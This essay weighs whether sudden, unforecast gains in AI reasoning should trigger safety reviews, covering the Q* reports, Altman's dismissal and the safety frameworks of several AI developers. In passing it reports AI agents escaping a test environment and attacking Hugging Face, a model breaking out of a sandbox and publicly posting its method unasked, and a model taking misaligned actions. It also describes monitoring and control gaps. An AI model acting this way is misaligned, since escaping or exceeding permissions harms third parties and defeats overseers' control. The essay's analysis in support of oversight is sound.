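# Sudden gains in AI reasoning as a reason for safety review

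## What a jump in reasoning is, and the 2023 report that raised the question

AI developers run safety tests on each new model before release, mostly for particular dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Occasionally a new model reasons much better than its developer expected, but these tests reveal no danger. People who work on AI governance disagree about whether the surprise alone justifies heightened review, meaning safety work beyond what is routine for a release: longer testing, outside evaluators, limits on use inside the company, or a decision by the board of directors. The question reached a wide public in November 2023 through a news story about OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

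### Q* and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, and by late Tuesday Altman had the job back. Later that week the Reuters story *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several staff researchers had written to the directors before the dismissal to warn of a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The story linked the warning to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"). One source said the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. It could only do grade-school math, but its success on such tests made the researchers very optimistic about what would follow.

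Even school arithmetic could cause alarm because a model that dependably finds the one right answer may be doing something closer to reasoning. The language models of the time were good at prose, which they produced by predicting the next word, but they could give quite different answers to the same question. The Decoder, a news site, reported that the problems Q* solved were also absent from its training data, which would rule out simple recall. The day before his dismissal, Altman told a summit in San Francisco that OpenAI had pushed "the frontier of discovery forward" within the last couple of weeks. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, took this as a possible reference to Q*.

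Very little of this rested on documents. Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, had not seen the letter, got no reply from the people said to have written it, and could not verify what Q* could do. Its sources also said the letter was one of a longer list of grievances, which included a worry about commercialising advances before understanding the consequences. But a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. The Pixel Envy blog post *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* compared the two stories and pointed out that neither requires anyone to believe in a breakthrough. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger that no letter had arrived and that it was unclear whether anyone had written one, according to the summary in AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter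 About AI Breakthrough* (2023). The Verge's source may well be one of The Messenger's two, so counting sources does not settle which account is right.

The one apparent confirmation from inside the company is also uncertain. In another version of the story, Reuters' *Before CEO Altman's firing, OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough*, a source said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had mentioned Q* to employees and said a letter went to the board. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that Murati had told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy.

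The board's explanation did not mention research. In the announcement that OpenAI (2023) published on the day of the firing, the directors wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered them in doing their job. Fortune (2023) reported that weekend that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told employees in a memo that the firing had nothing to do with the company's safety or security practices. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, resigned after Altman's return. In a statement that Fortune (2023) printed in December, she wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company.

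Toner gave a fuller account in a May 2024 interview, described in Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). She disputed the idea that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and accused Altman of withholding information from them for years and in some cases lying to them. By then OpenAI had the results of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of witnesses and gone through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's published summary attributes the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and rules out concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development as the cause. The summary came from a committee of the new board, which had good reason to want the affair closed, so one might discount it. New directors later cited the review against Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley,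 who held that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). But both camps deny that a research breakthrough was the cause, and because they agree on very little else, their agreement on this is better evidence than either side's statement alone.

More about Altman's dismissal came out under oath after Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company over its turn from non-profit to for-profit. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member in 2023, had voted for the dismissal. In a sworn interview from October 2025, whose released pages are reproduced in a LessWrong post, *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he described a 52-page memo, written at the request of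 the independent directors, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever had considered the removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. He repeated the main points in court, Reuters reported in *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Toner testified by video that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern that concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to oversight by the board, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*. Altman told the same court that he was honest and trustworthy.

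This chronology is strong evidence against Q* as the cause. A wish to remove Altman that dates from 2022 cannot have come from a demonstration in the autumn of 2023, and the change in the board's membership is enough to explain the timing without the letter. The testimony has weaknesses, though. The released pages are a fraction of a long day's questioning, so the absence of Q* from them proves little, and Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial. No court has resolved these questions. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late and, as Fortune (2026) noted, did not rule on their merits.

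The project was real, and OpenAI came to call it Strawberry internally. In September 2024 the company released it as a series of models called o1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI launches new series of AI models with 'reasoning' abilities* (2024). These were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Users had already found that models did better on hard problems when prompted to break them into smaller pieces. OpenAI trained o1 to do this unprompted, to try different strategies and to recognise its own mistakes. Models have since gone from grade-school sums to research mathematics, and from answering questions to acting on their own for days at a time. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of AI agents running on unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July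 2026 and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 separate actions over a weekend.

The researchers who were excited about Q* had good reason to be, whatever they wrote to the board, if anything. It is much less clear that Q* was a sudden jump rather than an early sign of a productive line of work.

### What counts as a jump

A capability jump is an improvement from one model to the next that clearly exceeds what the developer's own past trend predicted. Identifying one requires knowing the gain the developer expected, the gain it got, and the usual size of its forecasting errors.

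Suppose a developer tracks its models on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to compare models over time. Its last five models each gained between 4 and 6 points. Staff expect the next one to gain 5, and their forecasts usually miss by about 1. If the model gains 14 points, the surprise is 14 − 5 = 9 points, or nine times the usual error, and few people would attribute that to ordinary variation. If it gains 7, the surprise is only twice the usual error, and it is harder to decide whether the gain meets the "clearly" in the definition. Where to draw that line is a separate statistical question.

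A jump in reasoning is different from a high level of ability. If a new model has the best score in the world but gained only 5 points, as its makers forecast, that gain is not a jump, even if the model is the most dangerous in existence. A weak model can also improve far more than anyone expected and still be weak. Q*, as Reuters described it, did grade-school math and was at most a case of this kind, and nobody who worried about it can have thought that the math itself was the danger.

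A fast trend is also not a jump if it is steady. If a developer's models gain 14 points every time, the trend predicts another 14. Awkwardly, this means the same improvement can count as a jump at one company and as routine at another, and a company that forecasts large enough gains will never be surprised by one. One defense of the definition is that it is meant to detect a failure of understanding. When a model lands far from the forecast, its developer learns that it did not know what the training would produce, and may then wonder what else it got wrong. Someone who cares mainly about how quickly the world has to adapt will find this defense largely irrelevant, and will worry about the developer with steady 14-point gains.

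A jump in reasoning should appear across several tests that have little in common except the need to reason. If a model gains 20 points on one mathematics benchmark while its other scores stay on trend, its training data may have contained problems very similar to the test questions, the run may have been lucky, or the model may have really improved, but only at contest mathematics.

The public evidence is not enough to tell whether Q* met this standard, because OpenAI has published no forecast to compare it with. The staff's reported reaction suggests surprise, but they were excited about what the research might achieve later. To count as a jump, an existing model must already have performed better than forecast.

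### Small gains in reliability, large gains in what a model can finish

Most benchmark scores are averages over single questions, and such averages can hide a large change in what a model can do. The reason involves reliability, which is how often a model succeeds at the same kind of task across repeated tries, rather than whether it can succeed at all.

Some tasks fail if any step goes wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it finishes a 50-step task of this kind with probability *p*⁵⁰. That is about 8% at 95% per step, 61% at 99%, and 95% at 99.9%. The table adds a shorter and a longer task.

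| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Between the first row and the second, the model's accuracy on single steps rises by 4 percentage points, which takes it from usually failing the 50-step task to usually succeeding. On a chart of benchmark scores, the same change looks like a small gain on a test that is nearly solved. The model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the feasible length roughly five times longer.

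A developer that uses jumps as a trigger for review could make either of two mistakes, depending on what it measures. If it watches only single-question scores, it could miss the moment when its model becomes able to carry out long projects unattended. Watching only long tasks could lead it to see a sudden leap where the underlying skill had improved smoothly, and to treat the leap as a mystery even though the formula predicts it.

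The formula simplifies real work, partly because models can notice mistakes and go back to fix them. If a model with 95% reliability per step catches and fixes half of its mistakes, it fails at 2.5% of steps instead of 5%, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to 28%. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to recognise its mistakes, among other skills, so a reasoning model may do better on long tasks both by making fewer mistakes and by fixing more of them. Errors also tend to cluster. If a model always fails at one kind of step, it will fail every task that contains that step but may complete the rest, so no single value of *p* describes it well.

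How much reliability matters for safety depends on the kind of misuse or accident. A model that finds a working attack on a piece of software in only 1 try out of 100 is good enough for an attacker who can run it 100 times and easily check each result, because the chance of at least one success is 63%. But an agent that has to carry out a long operation with nobody to correct it, where a single clumsy action would expose it, needs to be reliable at every step.

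### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Reasoning benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics or programming, measure a model's ability but not its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Two models with identical scores might be equally capable of bypassing a test environment's restrictions, but one might do so whenever they interfere with its task, while the other stops and reports the problem.

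The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 displayed both ability and propensity. They had the skill to chain several attacks together and regain access to the internet, and they used it without permission. A test of hacking skill alone could have revealed the ability in advance but not the propensity. A rule based on jumps responds to a change in ability, so anyone writing one has to make an assumption about propensity: that it stays the same, that it shifts in some unknown way, or that better reasoning itself changes it. People who disagree about the rule often disagree about that assumption.

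### From a test result to the board

Research staff usually see a surprising result first, when they run benchmarks on a model that is still in training or has just finished. Safety staff then test the model under the company's safety framework, its published policy on how it tests for severe risks and responds to them. These frameworks commonly contain capability thresholds, which are levels of a specific dangerous ability, set in advance, that require stronger safeguards. The findings go to executives or an internal committee, who decide on the release, and the company reports its tests and decision in a document called a system card. The directors can dismiss the chief executive and have a duty of oversight under company law, but most of what they know about a model comes from the executives they oversee.

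Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release. Even a research prototype can circulate within a company. According to The Decoder, a demonstration of Q* had reportedly been circulating inside OpenAI for several weeks before Sam Altman's dismissal. A safety review that starts with the release decision can therefore start after the model is already in use.

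The OpenAI testimony is most useful for what it shows about this route. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models for safety before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Sutskever's memo to the directors describes what appears to be the same episode, about a model called GPT-4 Turbo. The memo is not independent corroboration, because Sutskever says in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* that the information came from Murati. He had not spoken to the lawyer concerned and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Although he was a director and the company's chief scientist, he had only a colleague's account and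 some screenshots to go on when he tried to establish whether a safety review had taken place.

Other accounts are consistent with this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey that Altman told the board three enhancements to GPT-4 had been approved when only one had. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release it had not been told about, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her testimony agrees with Toner's account on this point, though some readers might discount it because she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Murati wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his dismissal.

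The Decoder names Sutskever as the person reportedly responsible for developing Q*. If that is right, at least one director knew about the project from the inside, but it remains unclear whether the independent directors heard of it, and from whom. The disputed Q* letter, from researchers straight to the board, would have bypassed the executives. OpenAI has since set up a more formal channel, an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which it announced together with the WilmerHale findings.

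A hotline still depends on someone deciding that a result is worth reporting. The safety framework sets out what staff should do when a model crosses a capability threshold, but when a model merely turns out to be much better at reasoning than they expected, whoever is running the tests may have to decide whether to tell anyone higher up. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI employees decided in July 2026 how to test an unreleased model of unknown capability, whether to supervise it, and how soon to resume training and testing after they found its agents coordinating to escape.

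## The case for reviewing a model because it improved suddenly

A rule could settle that decision instead of leaving it to whoever runs the tests. Any model that beats the developer's forecast by a wide margin would get a heightened review, even if no one has found a danger. The strongest argument for such a rule has five premises.

1. Tests that a developer built for weaker models may no longer show the upper limit of what the new one can do.
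2. The developer chose its safeguards for the level of ability it expected.
3. Higher reliability makes routine some long tasks that earlier models rarely finished, including harmful ones.
4. A large surprise shows that the developer misunderstood its own system.
5. A release is hard to reverse, while a short review is not.

At least one developer has held a model back for this reason. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model progressed unusually fast during training, so the company held it for a 24-hour safety review before wide internal use. At that point, the company was worried about strong general abilities, not yet about a particular danger.

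OpenAI's example gives weaker support. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions rapid progress in the company's research as one reason for slowing down that summer. But the company also had two specific reasons, the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

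### Tests and safeguards built for weaker models

Many safety tests are informative only when the model fails. If it cannot do an easier task that a dangerous one requires, it presumably cannot do the dangerous one either, but a perfect score doesn't show whether it can. Anthropic had used a suite of automated research tasks this way, to show that its models could not yet greatly speed up AI research, but Mythos Preview did too well for the suite to show this. It also solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark, in each of ten tries.

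The remaining evidence was less conclusive. Anthropic surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limitations. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, based mostly on its performance in daily work, but was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model.

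An opponent can answer that a high level of ability makes a test useless, however fast the model got there. Anthropic's case supports this, because the models just before Mythos Preview had already outgrown the research suite. But speed still affects whether harder tests exist when the developer needs them. Suppose the hardest available tests remain informative for models up to 15 points stronger than the current one on the capability index from the earlier example. At 5 points per release, the developer would have three releases to write harder tests. A single gain of 14 points would use up nearly all of that margin.

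Safeguards have a similar margin. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets alert thresholds below each critical level of dangerous ability, so that it gets a warning if a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. The size of the gap depends on how much progress Google expects between assessments. Suppose the critical level is 100 and the alert threshold is 92. A model that scores 90 triggers no alert, and if the next version gains 14 points, it will pass the critical level before Google has had any warning to strengthen the safeguards. Google says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress is too fast for its safety buffer.

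OpenAI's monitoring also turned out to be too narrow. Until the summer of 2026, it focused on internal deployment and the largest training runs, which the company considered riskiest, and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The company then expanded its monitoring and began rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

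A sudden gain is most useful as a signal before a developer has measured the model's dangerous abilities directly. People who prefer fixed thresholds would say that the developer should rely on those direct measurements and match the safeguards to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works roughly like this. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at "Critical" it also requires safeguards during development. If developers could measure every relevant danger quickly and accurately, a jump would add nothing. But good measurements take longer to get than benchmark scores. Anthropic's tests with biology experts took so long that it ran them on an earlier version of Mythos Preview. A jump therefore supports a temporary hold on the model until such measurements are available, but not a lasting presumption that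 it is dangerous.

Some critics want more testing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the companies' policies, argues that tests should follow a regular schedule rather than depend on noticing jumps, because a jump may be too large for the safeguards by the time anyone notices it. That is a good reason not to rely on jumps alone, but a developer can do both. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, combines them in its template for smaller developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. The template calls for a full evaluation when a model first crosses a threshold of general ability, when effective training compute has grown fourfold since the last full evaluation, and in any case every six months.

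### Long tasks and looser supervision

As the 50-step example showed, a small gain in accuracy per step can make a long task routine. Hacking provides a real example. Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic later built a test from these flaws, and Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably. A skill that had rarely worked became one a user could count on. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, so it does not show that the model could have attacked ordinary users.

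Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model so far, even though it also called it the best-aligned model it had released. The company explained that people give a more capable model harder work and more access, and check on it less. Greater reliability may also reduce some risks, since a more reliable model misreads fewer instructions and refuses misuse more consistently. In Anthropic's adversarial tests, attempts to misuse Mythos Preview succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor.

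Both judgments can be true. Suppose a model does something reckless in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and staff give it 1,000 tasks a week. Its successor does so in 1 of every 2,000, but staff trust it more and give it 4,000 tasks a week. Reckless acts rise from one a week to two, and each can do more damage because the model is more skilled. The third premise therefore holds even if the model's propensities improve, provided people respond by supervising it less. This part of the argument would largely not apply to a developer that kept supervision constant, but the part about deliberate misuse still would.

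### What a surprise says about the developer

The fourth premise draws on an older observation, from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), that the language models of the time were predictable overall but unpredictable in specific abilities. A model's average error in predicting text fell smoothly as developers added data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), but individual skills could appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the version with 13 billion and 80% for the version with 175 billion.

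The authors, who worked at Anthropic, compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than the average for a season. They warned that harmful abilities might appear in the same way, which would make it hard to assure anyone before deployment that a model is safe.

Those models are now primitive, but the distinction still matters. It is more troubling when a model's overall score departs far from the forecast than when one unexpected skill appears, because the overall score was supposed to be predictable. This supports a jump rule. But a dangerous skill can emerge while the overall score stays on trend, and a rule based on jumps in general reasoning would miss it.

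A surprising gain may also have an ordinary explanation. If a developer forecasts by drawing a line through five earlier models, a large error may show only that the method is poor. The developer may also know exactly what caused the gain. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the advances in Mythos Preview and concluded that human researchers had made them without significant help from AI. This partly addressed the serious concern that AI systems had begun to speed up their own development, but the company could not publish the details and shared more of them only with outside reviewers.

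A developer can know why a model became more capable and still not know how it will behave. When Anthropic first let staff use early versions of Mythos Preview, it did not realize how much risk they posed. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a restricted computer and report back. The model did so, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several public websites. The company wrote of this and other incidents that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent." The model's conduct had surprised the company, as its ability had. A single case cannot establish that the two surprises usually occur together, but it does show that explaining a gain in ability is not enough to end the concern.

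### Whether a review is cheap and a release permanent

The fifth premise is that reviewing a model that turns out to be safe wastes some time, while releasing one with inadequate safeguards may do permanent damage. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, likewise warn of "potentially irreversible harms" from powerful AI without proper safeguards, and add that experts disagree about how likely these harms are.

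A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw published weights (the model's parameters) because anyone can copy them. Even when a company can switch a model off, doing so does not recover stolen data or undo an attack. Harm can also come before release, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

The time and resources a review takes are harder to dismiss. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It reported that stricter security had caused great cost and delays to its research, and that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it made the announcement.

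Competitors may also use the time. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the world might be less safe. This is a reasonable objection to a long pause. Delaying a single model by one or two weeks seems unlikely to change which company leads, though the same delay at every release would add up. The fifth premise is therefore convincing only if heightened reviews are short or the trigger rarely goes off.

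### How much a jump should change the odds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can show how much a jump is worth as a warning. Take a developer that thinks, before it sees any results, that there is a 5% chance its safeguards are inadequate for the new model. Suppose jumps occur in 60% of cases with inadequate safeguards and in 15% of the others. The chance of inadequacy after a jump is then

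(0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.03 ÷ 0.1725 ≈ 17%.

The same result is easier to see with whole numbers. Of 2,000 releases, 100 have inadequate safeguards, and 60 of those involve a jump. The other 1,900 have adequate safeguards, and 285 of them also involve a jump. A developer that reviews every jump will review 345 models, 60 of which have inadequate safeguards.

Now suppose jumps are so common, or defined so loosely, that they occur in 90% of the inadequate cases and 80% of the others. A jump then raises the chance of inadequacy from 5% to only about 5.6%.

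| | Jumps in 60% of inadequate cases, 15% of others | Jumps in 90% of inadequate cases, 80% of others |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inadequacy after a jump | 17% | 5.6% |
| Chance of inadequacy without a jump | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Reviews in 2,000 releases | 345 | 1,610 |
| Inadequate cases reviewed, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Reviews per inadequate case | about 6 | about 18 |

The looser trigger catches more of the releases with inadequate safeguards, but only because it sends most releases to review. It requires 18 reviews per inadequate case, hardly fewer than the 20 that random selection would require. A jump is a useful signal only if it occurs much more often when safeguards are inadequate than when they are adequate. It is four times as common in the first example, but only about 1.1 times as common in the second.

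Whether 17% is high enough to act on depends on the stakes. Suppose a review catches half of the inadequate cases it examines. In the first example, a review after a jump is worth its cost if the harm from a bad release is more than about 12 times that cost. Without a jump, the harm has to be about 83 times the cost. Reviewing only after a jump is therefore the right policy when the harm is between about 12 and 83 times the cost. With the looser trigger, that range narrows to between 36 and 78 times. Anyone who thinks the harm is above the top of the range should want a review of every release, and some would also limit the pace of development whether or not a jump occurs.

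All these percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, developers would have to record forecasts for many models and judge afterwards whether each model's safeguards had been adequate. The second premise gives some reason to expect jumps to be more common among models with inadequate safeguards, because safeguards chosen to match a forecast will be inadequate if the model exceeds that forecast by enough. But safeguards also fail for reasons such as a misconfigured server, which are no more likely after a jump.

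How the trigger is defined matters at least as much. Anthropic recalculated its capability index as it would have stood at each past release, to check whether every new model looked like a break from the trend at the time. An index that showed a break every time would resemble the second column of the table. Google is selective in another way. It repeats its full assessment for a new version of a model only if the version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the company's earlier reasons for finding the risk acceptable.

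The weakness of Google's approach is that its second condition requires a judgment about risk, which the trigger was supposed to make unnecessary. If staff consider only the dangers they already know about, the approach amounts to a threshold rule. It remains a jump rule only if they accept that a large, unexplained gain is itself a reason to doubt the old justification.

### What a heightened review could contain

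The more a gain exceeds the forecast, the more the developer should do. If the gain exceeds the forecast by twice the usual error, the developer might only repeat the benchmarks and look for leaked test questions. A gain that exceeds it by nine times the usual error would justify most of the measures below.

Limits on internal use come first because they protect the company while everything else is under way. When a few days of results showed large advances in Astra's programming and hacking abilities, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools and monitored every use of it as an agent. OpenAI took these steps because it could not rule out a specific danger, but they would suit an unexplained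 jump equally well. Staff who receive a highest-priority alert from the monitoring system have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The added tests should replace those that have become too easy for the model. Some should use a version of the model without its trained refusals, because refusals can hide an ability. The tests should also include long sessions in the tools that staff actually use. Anthropic's 24-hour review missed the most worrying behavior partly because it did not test the model enough on this kind of work.

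Outside evaluators can then check the developer's reasoning. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected AI safety organizations test Astra. Anthropic has rules for outside reviews of its Risk Reports, which regularly assess the overall risk from its models. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see nearly everything, and write a public commentary. Anthropic must arrange such a review if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits important information. It must also arrange an outside review, public or private, whenever its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, requests one. A sudden gain alone would not require a review, but the trust could request one because of it.

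A smaller step is to publish a written analysis. Anthropic commits to doing this when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analyzed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Both rules compare a model with earlier models rather than with a forecast, so fast but steady progress would trigger them as well as a sudden jump.

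An existing committee inside the company could run the review. OpenAI, for example, has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group assesses the remaining risk and advises leadership on whether a model is safe enough to deploy.

The board should hear early about a sudden gain. At Anthropic, the chief executive and another senior official approve a Risk Report and then share it with the directors, who need to give their own approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. In METR's template, the chief executive, an outside auditor and the whole organization are told as soon as a model crosses the general threshold. The board should hear about a jump just as quickly, and one page would be enough to give the forecast, the result, the usual error, who is already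 using the model, and under what limits. Directors may not be able to judge the benchmarks, but they could at least ask whether a safety review has taken place, and would not have to piece the answer together from screenshots as Sutskever did.

### When the review should end

A review with no end condition can turn into an indefinite pause, but one that simply ends on a set date gives staff little reason to find anything that would delay the release. METR's template sets both a deadline and a standard of evidence. A developer that cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities must halt frontier development until it can. METR cautions that this part of the template may be inadequate for the companies with the most advanced models.

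By contrast, OpenAI said it would keep its largest training run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment. It did not say how much evidence it needed, so outsiders cannot tell when the hold should end. The company was more concrete about another internal model, which had pursued misaligned actions during use. OpenAI replayed a small set of those situations with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and the company judged all the misses to be of low severity. A replay like this provides a clear, repeatable test for ending a hold, but it covers only kinds of failure that someone has already seen.

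When a jump prompts the review, the conditions can follow from the reasons for holding it. The developer should have tests that the model does not max out or, failing that, outside experts' upper estimate of its abilities. It should have tested its safeguards against the abilities it measured, not the ones it forecast. It should also be able to explain the gain to someone outside the team that produced it. To check the explanation, the developer can have staff predict the model's scores on new tests before running them. If the predictions fall within the usual error, the developer has regained some of the understanding that the surprise put in doubt.

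If the review finds that the model has crossed a capability threshold, the safety framework applies and the jump no longer matters. If the conditions are still unmet at the deadline, the directors should decide whether to extend the review, allow a restricted release or accept the uncertainty, and record their reasons.

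## The case for fixed danger thresholds instead

Supporters of capability thresholds think a developer should strengthen its safeguards when a model reaches a dangerous level of a specific ability, however fast it got there. Under this approach, a model that improves enormously at mathematics but stays below every threshold would get only routine tests.

The main attraction of a fixed threshold is that it specifies how a model could cause harm. If a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the developer knows roughly what to do: block such requests, look for people who get around the block, and stop thieves from copying the weights. The developer can't tell from a 14-point gain on a capability index which safeguards to use. In the earlier example of 2,000 releases, the jump rule triggered 345 reviews, and 285 of those were of models with adequate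 safeguards. A supporter of thresholds would call those 285 reviews a waste that direct tests for danger could have avoided.

A known threshold also gives staff something to prepare for. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said the earlier versions had led it to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company switched on its full set of safeguards against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025. Staff could hardly build such a system in a two-week review after an unexpected result, especially if nobody knew which danger the result pointed to.

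Another argument for fixed thresholds is the pressure to release. When a model has just produced the best results in a company's history, those who want to release it can easily persuade themselves that the gain was not so surprising. Staff who set a threshold a year earlier did not know which model it would delay or how much money would be at stake. This is a good reason to fix the rule in advance, but it supports a jump rule equally well if the developer also fixes the margin in advance.

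### How an if-then rule works

Under fixed danger thresholds, a company must introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. Anthropic calls these rules conditional, or "if-then", commitments. It published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fully tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The threat must be severe. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have carried it out with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be immediate or impossible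 to remedy. Three categories meet all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

Each category has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

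Staff run automated tests on a model, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. They use a version that rarely refuses, with the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what users might get the model to do. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for slower tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, before it recommends a verdict. If the verdict is Critical and OpenAI has not yet specified which safeguards would be sufficient, its rules require it to "halt further development".

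Astra was the first test of this last rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had Critical hacking ability. By 1 September it was sure that Astra did, according to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). The model had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws. Because the benchmark might have leaked into its training data, staff built another from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user's account.

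The safeguards matched the danger. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack and planted tempting targets around them. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after these targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September.

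This is good evidence for thresholds, because a named danger led to a real delay and to protections aimed at that danger. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still doing so, announcing that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". The company therefore had to decide how much safety was enough when it already had a finished or nearly finished model, which is the situation thresholds are meant to prevent. It had also continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. One can defend this by saying that the rule applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and that OpenAI made that judgment after improving the safeguards. But then the developer controls when the rule takes effect, because it controls when it makes the judgment.

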